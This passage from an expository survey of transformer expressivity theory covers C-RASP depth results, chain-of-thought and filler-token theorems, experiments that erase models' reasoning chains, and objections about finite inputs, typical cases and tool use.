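C-RASP also predicts how many layers a model needs. A program's depth is the number of prefix counts nested inside one another, so the majority program has depth one and the bracket program has depth two. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) proved that programs of depth k recognize the same languages as k-layer NoPE transformers that round everything to fixed precision except the sums inside attention. They also proved that each additional level of depth lets programs recognize new languages.

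Yang and colleagues use strings of alternating blocks, such as aabbba, which has three blocks. The theory predicts that k layers are enough to recognize strings with exactly k + 2 blocks, but not k + 3. They trained NoPE transformers with one to ten layers. With the predicted number of layers, accuracy was at least 95 percent on every task from three to eleven blocks, and 62 percent on the twelve-block task. With one layer fewer, accuracy was between 22 and 77 percent.

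This result supports the view that depth is a limit. It does not depend on an unproved conjecture, and unlike the earlier unconditional results on function composition, it applies to a single set of weights for all lengths. But the number of layers depends on the number of blocks, not on the length of the input, and constant-depth circuits can easily recognize all of these languages. One layer per block is also a much faster increase than the five layers per doubling that Merrill and Sabharwal measured on shuffles. Their models only had to work at lengths that appeared in training, which may explain part of the difference.

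In another respect, C-RASP is too pessimistic, because it can add and subtract counts but cannot multiply them. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, proved that transformers can compare polynomials in the counts, even with no mask and no positional encoding. For example, a transformer can check whether the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's. Suppose a string has three a's and six b's, followed by an end marker. One attention head computes the fraction of the ten positions that hold a's, which is 0.3. If the network keeps this value at the a's, sets it to 0 elsewhere and averages again, it gets 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The fraction of b's is 0.6, and keeping that value only at the end marker gives an average of 0.06. The first average is larger, which is correct because 3² is more than 6. C-RASP can't do this because it averages only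 true-or-false values. Sälzer and colleagues found that transformers learn such tasks efficiently, so a task with no C-RASP program is not always hard to learn.

The idealized learner's theorem doesn't say how many examples are enough. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, derived a first bound for a different learner, which guesses all the weights at random until they fit the training examples. If each weight has Q possible values, the error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of examples N satisfies

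N ≥ (M log Q + 3 log(2/δ))/ε

M is the number of weights that must have the right values for the model to contain a small transformer that implements the program. M grows in proportion to the model's width, while the total number of weights grows with the square of the width. Learning a simple program therefore takes fewer examples than a bound based on all the weights would suggest.

The numbers are still large. For the bracket program in a seven-layer model of width 64, M is more than 43,000. With 16 possible values per weight, the bound requires at least 12 million examples to guarantee an error below 1 percent. Guessing until 43,000 weights are right would also take far too long to be practical. Most importantly, the bound doesn't cover longer inputs, because it assumes that test strings come from the same distribution as training strings. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call the bound preliminary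 and did not test it on trained models.

### Looking things up by content

The main objection to C-RASP is that it leaves out much of what attention does. In a real transformer, a head compares the current token with earlier ones and attends to those that match, whereas every head in C-RASP takes a plain average, whatever the tokens are.

A C-RASP program can imitate a lookup only by treating each possible match separately. To predict which letter usually follows the current one, Huang and colleagues' program keeps a count for every pair of letters. Three letters require 9 counts and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens requires 2.5 billion, whereas a transformer needs two layers with one head each. If the items to match are m-bit strings, the program must distinguish 2ᵐ of them.

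*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* proves that C-RASP needs exponentially large programs for a retrieval task that softmax transformers solve efficiently, and it reports the same gap in trained models. It also gives k-hop induction as a direct counterexample to C-RASP's predictions. In this task, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, moves to the token after it, and repeats this k times. The task is hard by C-RASP's measure, but small transformers learned it and continued to work on longer inputs.

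The objection applies more to C-RASP than to the theorem about the idealized learner. That theorem is about limit transformers, which compare tokens in the ordinary way, and Huang and colleagues applied it to induction heads without writing a C-RASP program. Such a program is a convenient way to show that a limit transformer exists, but the theorem may still apply when there is no program or only an enormous one.

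Lookup also raises a vocabulary problem. If no token may repeat, a string can't be longer than the alphabet, so "copying without repeats" has no long inputs unless the alphabet grows. Huang and colleagues avoided this by redefining the task as copying the same string over and over. Sarrof and colleagues (2026) addressed it more directly with an extension called C*-RASP, which *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) describes and applies to chain of thought. In C*-RASP, the alphabet has a finite part, which works as before, and an unlimited part. A program can check whether two symbols from the unlimited part match, but it can't depend on which symbols they are.

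C*-RASP has its own guarantee for an idealized learner that now trains on growing vocabularies as well as longer inputs. The original theorem required the model to treat positions by their distance from each other rather than their absolute place, and the extension applies a similar condition to symbols. This gives a theoretical reason why index hints help with addition, since the letters that label the columns matter only because they match. Kraus and colleagues describe their own markers as a generalization of the same idea. Longer numbers need more labels, however, so if a model has labels for only 50 columns, the guarantee does not cover a 51st.

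## The view that chain of thought supplies the missing depth

According to the third view, a model that writes out its steps overcomes the depth limit because the written tokens supply the missing depth. Theory supports this if the chain of thought is long enough. The evidence from trained models is harder to interpret because training on written steps also gives a model more to learn from, and experiments have to separate that benefit from the extra depth.

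### One more pass for every token

During a forward pass, information moves only upwards through the layers. Layer 3 can use what layer 2 computed at the same position or earlier ones, but a result from the last layer can't go back to the first. Writing a token gets around this, because the token records a result from the last layer and enters the next pass at the first layer, so every layer can work on it.

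In the earlier example, four swaps took the cups from ABCDE to CBEDA. A model with a chain of thought can write the row after each swap:

BACDE, BCADE, BCEDA, CBEDA

Suppose that each row is a single token. To write the third row, the model needs only the second row and the third instruction. Attention heads can fetch both, and the feed-forward network can look up the result in a table of 120 × 120 cases. If g₁, g₂, … are the instructions and Pₜ is their running product after t steps, each new token is

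Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ · gₜ

However long the list is, each pass does the same small task and never has to combine more than two rearrangements. Together, the passes add up to far more depth than merging the instructions in pairs would need.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied the same idea to arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. They used whole numbers modulo a prime to avoid fractions and rounding. Modulo 7, a chain might be

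(2 + 3) × 4 − 6 = 5 × 4 − 6 = 6 − 6 = 0

Each step carries out one operation and copies everything else. Both tasks are at least as hard as any problem in NC1, so if TC0 ≠ NC1, a single forward pass cannot give the answer at every length. With the chain, five layers of fixed width are enough for expressions of any length, and four are enough for equations, although the weights may differ from one maximum length to another. Because of the copying, an expression with n operations needs n rewrites of up to about n symbols each, so the length of the chain grows roughly as n².

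Feng and colleagues extended the construction to dynamic programming, a general method that solves a problem by filling in a table with the answers to smaller ones. They also trained transformers on four tasks, including computing the edit distance between two strings. Models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60 percent accuracy, while models trained on the intermediate steps learned to write complete solutions.

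### A circuit written out gate by gate

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a transformer that writes T tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates, whatever its depth. Each token is the output of one gate. For example, a four-gate circuit for the parity of two bits becomes four tokens written after the two input bits.

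| Position | What the model computes there | Value for the input 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | position 1 OR position 2 | 1 |
| 4 | position 1 AND position 2 | 0 |
| 5 | NOT position 4 | 1 |
| 6 | position 3 AND position 5 | 1 |

The positional encodings store the type of each gate and the positions of its inputs. At each step, attention fetches the input values and the feed-forward network applies the gate. The vectors need only about log n entries, enough to identify every position, and each entry needs only a fixed number of bits. Without a chain of thought, such transformers can compute only functions in AC0. Parity has small circuits but is not in AC0, so the gain from a chain is proven without any conjecture.

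A second version of the theorem makes precise the idea that every token adds a pass. With polynomially wide vectors and logarithmic precision, a transformer that writes T tokens has the same power as a circuit with about T + 1 gates, where each gate can compute any function in TC0. Each forward pass acts as one gate, and the chain connects the gates in sequence.

Because the circuit is in the positional encodings, these theorems are non-uniform: they allow a different transformer for every input length.

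Li and colleagues also tested whether chain of thought helps by adding depth or by supplying extra training labels. They trained some small transformers on only the final answer, some to also predict the running results at the input positions in a single pass, and some to write the running results as a chain of thought. On sequences of rearrangements of five objects, only the models with a chain did well. The others mostly scored around 20 percent, the rate for guessing a number between 1 and 5, even with the extra labels. A single layer with a chain was enough for repeated squaring modulo a prime, which also seems to need many sequential steps. On addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, shallow models with the extra labels did well up to moderate lengths, though a chain still helped on longer inputs.

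The researchers scored the chain models by supplying the correct chain and counting a success only when the model predicted every token in it. A model that passes would also write the correct chain unaided if it always chose its most probable token, so supplying the chain does not make the test more lenient.

### What each length of chain can compute

The theorems in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) need only a single set of weights for all input lengths. They compare transformers that write a chain of thought with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols one cell at a time on a long tape. A transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes t tokens on an input of length n in roughly n²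 + t² steps, because every pass attends to all the earlier tokens.

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute | Known limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | some or all of TC0 | not five cups, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| About log n | at least as much as with none | still inside TC0 |
| About n | every regular language, including five cups | only problems solvable in roughly n² steps |
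| About n² | also finding routes over one-way links | only problems solvable in roughly n⁴ steps |
| Any polynomial number | every problem solvable in polynomial time | nothing beyond polynomial time |

Short chains add little because a circuit can check every possible chain in parallel. If the input has 1,024 tokens and the chain has ten bits, there are only 1,024 possible chains. The circuit has a separate part for each chain, which checks whether the model would write it and, if so, outputs the answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens instead of two, the number of chains is about n to the power 15.6, which is large but still polynomial. Li and colleagues used this argument to show that chains of about log n tokens leave a transformer within TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete reasoning problem for which a chain that short would help.

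The hardest part of simulating a Turing machine is finding what is on the tape. The chain records every symbol written and every move, but the model has to work out where the machine is now and when it last wrote there. An attention head can average the moves so far, which gives the current position divided by the number of steps. Position 3 becomes 3/10 at step 10 and 3/20 at step 20, so the model can't recognize it as the same position by comparing these values directly.

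Merrill and Sabharwal solved this with layer normalization. If x is the position and i the number of steps, the model forms the vector

(x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i)

and rescales it to length one. The i cancels, so position 3 always becomes about (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22). The product of two such vectors is exactly 1 when the positions match and less than 1 otherwise, so hard attention can find the match. The differences can be tiny, however. For positions 3 and 4 the product is about 0.997, but for positions 1,000 and 1,001 it falls short of 1 by only about 5 × 10⁻¹³. The proof assumes saturated attention, which can act on a difference of any size, and a slightly generalized form of layer normalization. Ordinary soft attention would need enormous weights to do the same.

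Even when a chain of thought is already as long as the input, a sufficiently longer one lets transformers solve more problems. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that, for any reasonable function r(n) ≥ n of the input length n and any ε > 0, chains of about r(n)^(1 + ε) tokens solve some problems that chains of about r(n) tokens cannot. For example, some problems can be solved with about n^1.01 tokens but not with about n.

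The proof starts from a classical theorem that more time lets Turing machines solve more problems. Translating from transformers to machines and back loses efficiency, so this separates only chains of length t from chains of length t⁹. Le and colleagues narrowed the gap by padding the input with blank symbols. If a slightly longer chain added nothing, padding would imply the same of the next increase, and repeating this would contradict the t⁹ result. Their theorem does not depend on an unproved conjecture, whereas the claim that a log-precision transformer gains anything from a chain of length n does. But padding does not work for chains shorter than the input, and the theorem does not identify a natural task that needs the longer chain.

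### How short can the chain be?

Writing one running product per input symbol takes a lot of computation, but *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) points out that few results rule out a shorter chain that does the same job. The most detailed results are for hard attention, where Amiri and colleagues prove in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that any chain for parity must grow in proportion to the input's length.

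Hahn's argument for a single pass can be extended to a chain of thought. An opponent first fixes some of the input so that every vector depends on only a few of the symbols still free. Each token in the chain then depends on a bounded number of free symbols, and the opponent can fix those too. If the chain is much shorter than the input, this determines every token in it, including the answer, while most of the input is still free. This cannot happen if the transformer computes parity, because parity depends on every bit.

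The same method gives lower bounds for other tasks.

| Task | Tokens needed with hard attention | Best chain known |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | proportional to N | proportional to N |
| Middle digit of the product of two N-digit numbers | at least proportional to N | about N log N, for the whole product |
| Median of N numbers | proportional to N | proportional to N |
| Routes in a network with E one-way links and V points | proportional to E log V | proportional to E log V |

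A hard-attention transformer can recognize a regular language without chain of thought if the language is in AC0, and otherwise needs a chain that grows in proportion to the length of the input.

A four-layer transformer with soft attention, by contrast, can compute parity without a chain of thought. The open question for soft attention is whether training could find a short chain that works. Amiri and colleagues tested this by training transformers to write only every kth running parity on strings of up to 500 bits. The models succeeded when k was at most about 3. They also found that two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, wrote chains that grew at least in proportion to the input's length on parity and multiplication.

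Parity, multiplication and the median are all in TC0, so chain of thought evidently helps with tasks that are hard to learn as well as tasks that may be impossible to express without it.

### Filler adds width and loops add depth

Filler tokens make a forward pass wider but not deeper, so they help when a task splits into many independent parts. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) used 3SUM, the task of deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero, with each digit added modulo 10. If six dots follow the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the model can add one pair at each dot, giving 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90. In the next layer, it can check at each dot whether a third item brings that sum to 00. Adding 10 to the sum of 73 and 27 does, so the answer is yes.

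Each running product depends on the one before it, whereas no filler dot depends on another dot's result. A transformer with any polynomial number of filler tokens remains in TC0, so it can't solve the five-cup problem at every length unless TC0 = NC1.

A four-layer model with 34 million parameters solved 3SUM perfectly when given filler dots. Its advantage over models without filler grew with list length, up to the 12-item maximum tested, even though those models trained for five times as many steps. But models learned to use the dots only when their training also included chains of thought that listed the pair sums in a fixed order. They did not learn this from chains whose later steps depended on earlier results.

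When Pfau and colleagues wrote, tests of Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found no benefit from filler. More recent open models do benefit slightly. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy at recalling two numerical facts and adding them from 21.1 to 24.1 percent, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3 to 35.6 percent. Filler placed before the question had no effect, as expected, since the causal mask prevents those positions from attending to the question.

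Looping instead adds depth by running the same block of layers several times. Intermediate results stay in the vectors rather than becoming tokens, as *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) describes. Each round passes on the vectors at every position, whereas a step in a chain of thought passes on one token. For 1,024 shuffles of five cups, about ten rounds of looping can therefore replace 1,024 written tokens.

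Merrill and Sabharwal showed in their work on padding that combining filler with loops raises the power of transformers to the class NC, the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with a depth of at most some fixed power of log n. Most theorists believe that NC is smaller than the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time, which transformers can reach with long chains of thought. To get this extra power, the model has to write its tokens one after another.

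### The ceiling of a task

The theorems so far show that some transformer can solve a task if it writes enough. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, asked what a model that has already been trained can do without the content of its chain. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit can reach on it. For circuits of depth at most d and size at most nˢ, the ceiling at input length n is

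shallowₙ(d, s) = the highest value of Pr[C(x) = y(x)] over all such circuits C

where x is a random input, y(x) is the right answer, and the circuits may use majority gates and random bits. The definition fixes d and s before n grows. Otherwise, at any one length, a large enough circuit could simply store every answer, and every ceiling would be 1.

Three theorems follow from one fact: a fixed number of forward passes, run one after another, is still a constant-depth circuit.

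The Necessity theorem concerns replacing a chain of thought with text that does not depend on its content, such as filler or a copy of the question. Producing the replacement and answering from it takes only a fixed number of shallow steps, so accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling for constant-depth circuits, however the model was trained.

Their Depth theorem rules out shallow imitations of the chain. If a shallow circuit could produce chains with nearly the same distribution as the model's own, the model could answer from them almost as accurately. The whole procedure would still be shallow, so its accuracy could not exceed the ceiling. The distance between the two distributions must therefore be at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. This distance ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no chains in common. If the ceiling is 1/60 and the model is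 always right, the distance is at least 59/60.

Locality, the last of the three, nearly restates how the model works. The model reads its finished chain and answers in one pass, so a constant-depth circuit can compute the answer from the chain.

Using these theorems requires knowing the ceiling. For A5, the group of 60 five-cup rearrangements, the ceiling is the guessing rate of 1/60 plus an amount that shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. The proof refines the disguise argument that ruled out 60 percent accuracy on random lists, and turns a circuit with even a slight advantage over guessing into one that is always right. It assumes a slightly stronger form of TC0 ≠ NC1, in which TC0 circuits fail at every large enough length. If the two classes are equal, A5's ceiling is 1 and Necessity places no limit on it.

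### Erasing the chain in small models

He and colleagues trained small transformers on A5 and three other groups. The first is addition modulo 60. The second, A4 × Z5, combines even rearrangements of four cups with addition modulo 5. Order matters in this group, but a few rounds of counting are enough to find the product. The third is S5, all 120 rearrangements of five cups. Its accuracy ceiling is twice the guessing rate, because a circuit can count whether the total number of swaps is odd or even and then guess among the remaining 60.

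Models that learned to write the running products reached an accuracy of 1.000 on A5 at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to the chance rate of 1/60 (about 0.0167). Models trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also depended on the chain. At length 32, they scored 0.709 to 0.804 with their chains and 0.014 to 0.019 without them.

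Other models learned to answer in a single pass, with the correct running product as a training target at every position. On A5, accuracy collapsed at length 16 with two layers and at length 64 with four, while eight layers still gave 0.886 at length 64. The number of positions a model could track levelled off at about 8 with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. This is good evidence that depth limits a single pass on this task, since the models had labels for every step and more layers extended their range.

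The drop after erasing is much weaker evidence, as the results at length 128 for four-layer models show.

| Group | Guessing rate | Ceiling | Trained with a chain, chain erased | Trained to answer in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 60 | 1/60 | 1 | 1/60 | 1 |
| A4 × Z5 | 1/60 | 1 | 1/60 | 1/4 |
| S5 | 1/120 | 1/60 | 1/120 | 1/60 |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/60 |

Models whose chains were erased fell to the guessing rate on every group, including the two whose ceiling is 1. They also fell to chance on A5 at length 8, where a four-layer model trained without a chain succeeds. The circuit limit cannot explain either result, because shallow computation is enough in both cases. A more likely explanation is that these models learned to copy the answer from the end of the chain instead of computing it from the input. He and colleagues accept this explanation for the groups with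 a ceiling of 1. Necessity gives only an upper limit on accuracy after erasing, so it does not predict that a model will fall to chance when the ceiling is above chance or the input is short. If the conjecture holds, necessity does predict that no change in training could prevent the drop on A5 once inputs are long enough.

The one-pass models did not always reach their theoretical limits either. On A4 × Z5, they computed the part of the product that doesn't depend on order and guessed among the four remaining possibilities, for an accuracy of 1/4. The circuit boundary lies between A4 × Z5 and A5, but the trained models began to fail as soon as order mattered. The shortfall on A4 × Z5 is therefore due to training, not the circuit limit. Training also explains why models trained only on the final answer stayed near the guessing rate even on addition modulo 60 with eight numbers.

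The researchers also shortened the chain by having models write only every kth running product. Accuracy stayed at the guessing rate with every shortened chain, and they concluded that a chain helps only if its length grows with the input. But with k = 2, the chain is half as long and still grows with the input, and it failed too. Depth was not the obstacle in that case, because each step has to combine the last product with only two new elements, and a four-layer model can track about 30 elements in one pass.

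At fixed precision, with rounding after each operation, one pass stays inside AC0, so accuracy on parity provably falls to about 1/2 on long enough inputs, without relying on any conjecture. Yet models trained to answer in one pass, again with targets at every position, scored at least 99.7 percent in 15 of 18 runs at lengths from 8 to 256, still far from that limit.

### Erasing the chain in language models

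The same pattern appears in Qwen3, a family of open language models, which He and colleagues tested at sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters. They described group elements as rotations of an object and asked for its final orientation. With up to 2,048 tokens of thinking, the largest model got 62 percent right after four rotations, 29 percent after eight and 4 percent after sixteen. With filler in place of the chain, no model scored above 3 percent at any length.

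The results for the two groups with a ceiling of 1 were almost the same. On addition modulo 60, the largest model scored 60 percent on four elements with its chain and 1 percent with filler. On A4 × Z5, it scored 65 and 3 percent. The researchers had expected filler to do little harm on these groups, but report that this "did not hold". Combining four elements takes only two rounds of pairwise merging, so the circuit limit doesn't explain the failure at this length, even on A5. These models had learned to solve such problems by writing out the steps, but not in one pass.

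Accuracy with the full chain also fell as the number of rotations grew, which He and colleagues connect to their Depth theorem. But accuracy fell at least as fast on addition modulo 60, which has no depth limit, from 60 percent with four elements to 14 percent with eight and 1 percent with sixteen. The decline therefore needs an explanation that covers both tasks. Errors in the written steps or the cap on thinking tokens could explain both.

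The final experiment used mathematics problems. Replacing the chain with filler lowered four models' scores by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Qwen3-32B's score fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and by 69 points on the 2025 one. Nobody knows the ceiling for such problems, and the idea hardly applies to a fixed set of questions, because a circuit could store all the answers. The experiment shows that these models rely heavily on their chains, but not how much the problems require one.

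When Qwen3-32B had to answer 2024 AIME problems from only the first 25, 50 or 75 percent of its chain of thought, it got 13, 33 and 60 percent of them right. The part it kept already contained the right answer in 16, 38 and 68 percent of cases. So the model could rarely finish the remaining work in one pass, and mostly succeeded when the answer was already written down.

Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model or benchmark. This fits this explanation, since a model can still read a sentence that states the answer wherever it appears. Shuffling individual tokens hurt accuracy as much as erasing the chain. He and colleagues argue that putting the tokens back in order is serial work that one pass cannot do. However, they also prove that two transformers can write identical chains, yet after a shuffle one is still always right while the other falls almost to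 chance. Accuracy can therefore drop after shuffling because of how a model reads its chain, even when one pass would be enough to recover the answer.

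## The view that limits at unbounded length say little about real models

The circuit theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but real models only run on finite inputs. Some researchers therefore doubt that the theorems are very relevant to real systems. Their objections concern finite inputs, growing depth, typical inputs and outside tools.

### Finite windows and enormous tables

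Kolaitis and Sengupta call unlimited input length a "useful abstraction". A real model has a context window, a fixed maximum number of tokens it can read, such as 256,000. It can therefore receive only finitely many inputs, and a large enough table could hold the right answer to each. *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (2024) argues similarly, but more formally, that any single language model is a finite-state machine, so it can't do everything a Turing machine can, but larger models can match larger computations. A laptop has the same limit because its memory is finite, and few people worry about that.

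The table quickly becomes too large to be practical. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) uses a table of all possible conversations to argue that computability theory can't rule out a program that passes for human. That table would be finite but far too large to fit in the observable universe, so Aaronson thinks the better question is how fast the necessary resources grow. For the five-cup problem, with the 60 rearrangements in A5, a table covering every list of 45 shuffles would need about 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

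But a network with several layers can avoid one giant table by splitting the list into blocks, looking up the net effect of each block, and repeating the process on the results. For 4,096 shuffles, the sizes are as follows.

| Rounds of lookup | Shuffles merged at a time | Entries in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | about 10⁷²⁸³ |
| 2 | 64 | about 6 × 10¹¹³ |
| 3 | 16 | about 3 × 10²⁸ |
| 4 | 8 | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
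| 6 | 4 | about 13 million |
| 12 | 2 | 3,600 |

Better methods may exist, but this one shows that the finite-length objection is hopeless for a very shallow network and quite reasonable for one with a few more rounds. Aaronson concedes that a statement about unlimited growth need not logically imply anything about inputs of size 10,000. But he thinks people who reject a complexity argument on these grounds should make a falsifiable claim, which for transformers means specifying a depth and a length.

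### How far would 80 layers reach?

Lance Fortnow's blog post *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025) uses TC0 as a rough model of neural networks. A reader asked why the model assumes constant depth when each new frontier model seems to have more layers than the last. Fortnow replied that asymptotic results are hard to match to real systems. He had the impression that networks were getting shallower and wider, although "shallow" still meant hundreds of layers.

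In Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the number of layers grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. The models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters have 32, 80 and 126 layers, so the largest has about fifty times the parameters of the smallest but only about four times the layers. The pairwise method needs depth to grow only as log n, though, so a small increase in depth lets a model follow many more shuffles. Below are two estimates of how many shuffles each model could follow in one pass, both based on Merrill and Sabharwal's work on logarithmic depth.

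| Layers | Their general construction | Their fit to trained models, extended |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | about 1,000 |
| 80 | 262,144 | about 1 million |
| 126 | about 1.1 billion | about 780 million |

If either estimate is roughly right, an 80-layer model would run out of depth only on inputs that fill a very large context window.

These are rough estimates because nobody knows the true constants. The construction gives a number of layers that is sufficient but may be more than necessary. The fit comes from models with 6 to 24 layers trained only on this task, while a language model also needs its layers for other things. The fit predicts that eight layers can track about 31 elements, but He and colleagues' eight-layer models tracked about 110.

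A more serious reply is that models may not use their layers to carry out more steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, made Llama 3.1 70B skip one layer at a time on ten school mathematics problems and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed. Skipping a layer in the second half for the earlier tokens had almost no effect on the computations for later tokens, apart from a few layers near the top. The second half seemed mostly to refine the prediction of the next token.

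They also expected models to rely on later layers for questions with more steps, but found no sign of this on harder mathematics problems or on questions that chain more facts. When they compared a shallow Qwen model with a deeper one, layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the deeper model seemed to spread the same computation over more layers. Depth is still useful, since deeper models tended to score higher among the 132 models they compared, even after they controlled for other aspects of scale. The experiments also show only what ordinary training produces, so they don't establish what 80 layers could do after training on shuffles.

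The results for Qwen3-32B are harder for the sceptic to explain. The model has 64 layers, enough for about 100,000 shuffles according to the fitted line, yet without its chain of thought it could not combine even four rotations. The sceptic can say that a lack of depth did not cause this failure.

Theorists had mostly treated non-uniformity, the freedom to use an unrelated circuit for each input length, as a technicality. Fortnow now thinks it matters more, because a long training run finds the weights in advance and each larger model gets new ones. Nobody has proved that non-uniform TC0 does not contain NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Fortnow would find it "incredibly surprising" if TC0 contained all the problems solvable in polynomial time, let alone NEXP. His post is a good reason to be humble about what theorists have proved, but it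 gives no particular reason to expect training to find a shallow solution to the five-cup problem.

### Worst cases and typical cases

A model that fails on one strange input at each length fails infinitely often, but its users may never notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, make this point about a different impossibility result, an earlier proof that every language model must give wrong answers on infinitely many inputs. They prove that the probability of meeting such an input can still be made as small as we like, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. The amount of data needed could be far more than anyone has. Both results can hold because an infinite set of inputs can be very improbable. For example, there are infinitely many prompts longer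 than a billion words, and nobody sends them.

Worst-case proofs can also go wrong by covering too many kinds of data. In 2024, van Rooij and colleagues claimed to prove that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that their proof allows the data to come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, whereas human behaviour is highly structured. The same proof would show that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although they had already learned to do so. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

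*LLM Complexity* (2026) finds that worst-case running time alone doesn't adequately explain how many tokens language models use on algorithmic tasks. It proposes measuring a task's difficulty by how accuracy changes with the number of tokens, and ranks twelve tasks this way for five models.

Still, some tasks are hard on typical inputs. He and colleagues distinguish three degrees of difficulty. A task is inherently serial if no constant-depth circuit family solves it on every input. It is average-case serial if every such family fails on at least some fixed fraction of long inputs, and maximally serial if none does noticeably better than guessing. The difference matters for deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. This task is probably inherently serial, but if the network is random and has many links, almost every pair of points is connected, so a circuit that always answers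 "yes" is nearly always right.

The five-cup problem has no easy typical case like this, because any list of shuffles can be converted into a random one whose answer gives the answer to the original. It is maximally serial if a slightly stronger form of TC0 ≠ NC1 holds. Aaronson gives discrete logarithms, which are used in cryptography, as another problem where random inputs are as hard as any.

People rarely ask a chatbot to combine random shuffles. Their prompts may contain long chains of dependent steps, as a legal history or a large program can, but they often also contain shortcuts, such as a story restating where everyone is. Aaronson notes that it is difficult to define the instances that "normally arise in practice", and nobody has worked out which degree of difficulty applies to everyday prompts. The average-case objection is therefore a strong argument against applying the theorems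 to ordinary use in general, but a weak one when a task is known to be hard on average.

### Systems that write and run code

Deployed systems don't have to answer in one pass. They can write long chains of thought, and many can also run programs. A program that tracks five cups as they are shuffled needs only a list of five names and a loop that reads each instruction and rearranges the list, so it is the same length for ten shuffles or ten million. The model writes perhaps a hundred tokens, and an ordinary computer runs the program.

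The best practical objection is that a model can run a program, but this accepts the limit on a single pass and works around it. Guerzhoy notes that people do something similar when they use pen and paper to execute an algorithm that their working memory can't hold. The theorems still apply to each token the model writes, including the ones that determine whether it runs a program. The tool doesn't help if a tracking problem appears deep in a long report and the model answers without using it.

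The data also have to reach the program. If the list is already in a file, the program can read it exactly. If the model has to retype a long list with many repeated items, that is a version of the copying task on which small transformers failed to generalize to longer inputs. If the swaps are described in prose, the model has to turn each one into an instruction before the loop can run. Tools therefore remove the depth limit from the calculation, but the model can still make mistakes in setting it up.

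### An argument that claims too much

Sceptics are understandably wary of complexity arguments about AI. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) claim that language models and agents built on them can't carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity, or check whether others have done so correctly. They correctly observe that the amount of computation in a pass depends on the number of tokens, not on how hard the question is, and they put it at about N²d operations for N tokens and vectors of length d. They conclude that if a prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is less than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate".

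A transformer does more computation when it generates more tokens, and with enough tokens it can simulate any polynomial-time computation. The main mistake is to treat the computation for one token as the computation for the whole answer. The user hwayne, commenting on yonkeltron's link to *Hallucination Stations*, compared this to arguing that a processor can't sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work per clock cycle.

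Two of Sikka and Sikka's examples fail even without a long chain. One is matrix multiplication. Two matrices with 100 rows and columns contain 20,000 numbers, and the schoolbook method multiplies pairs of numbers a million times. With one token per number, the input length N is 20,000 and N² is 400 million. A constant-depth circuit with majority gates can also multiply the matrices, since each entry of the result is a sum of products. So neither the operation count nor the TC0 bound rules out matrix multiplication.

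The other example is listing every string of k tokens, which takes exponentially long because the list is exponentially long. Sikka and Sikka say that a model can't even count the strings, but counting them doesn't require listing them. With two tokens and k = 10, the count is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A slow method for a task doesn't show that the task is hard, and their proof has the same gap. It cites the time-hierarchy theorem, which shows that some problems solvable in a larger amount of time can't be solved in a smaller one. The theorem doesn't show that every task with an n³ algorithm is such a problem.

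Sikka and Sikka's claim about checking is a little better than its critics allow. hwayne objects that checking a solution can be much easier than finding it, which is true of many problems. But no fast general method is known for their example, which is checking that a route through a set of cities is the *shortest* possible. This difficulty affects every computer, so it isn't a special weakness of language models.

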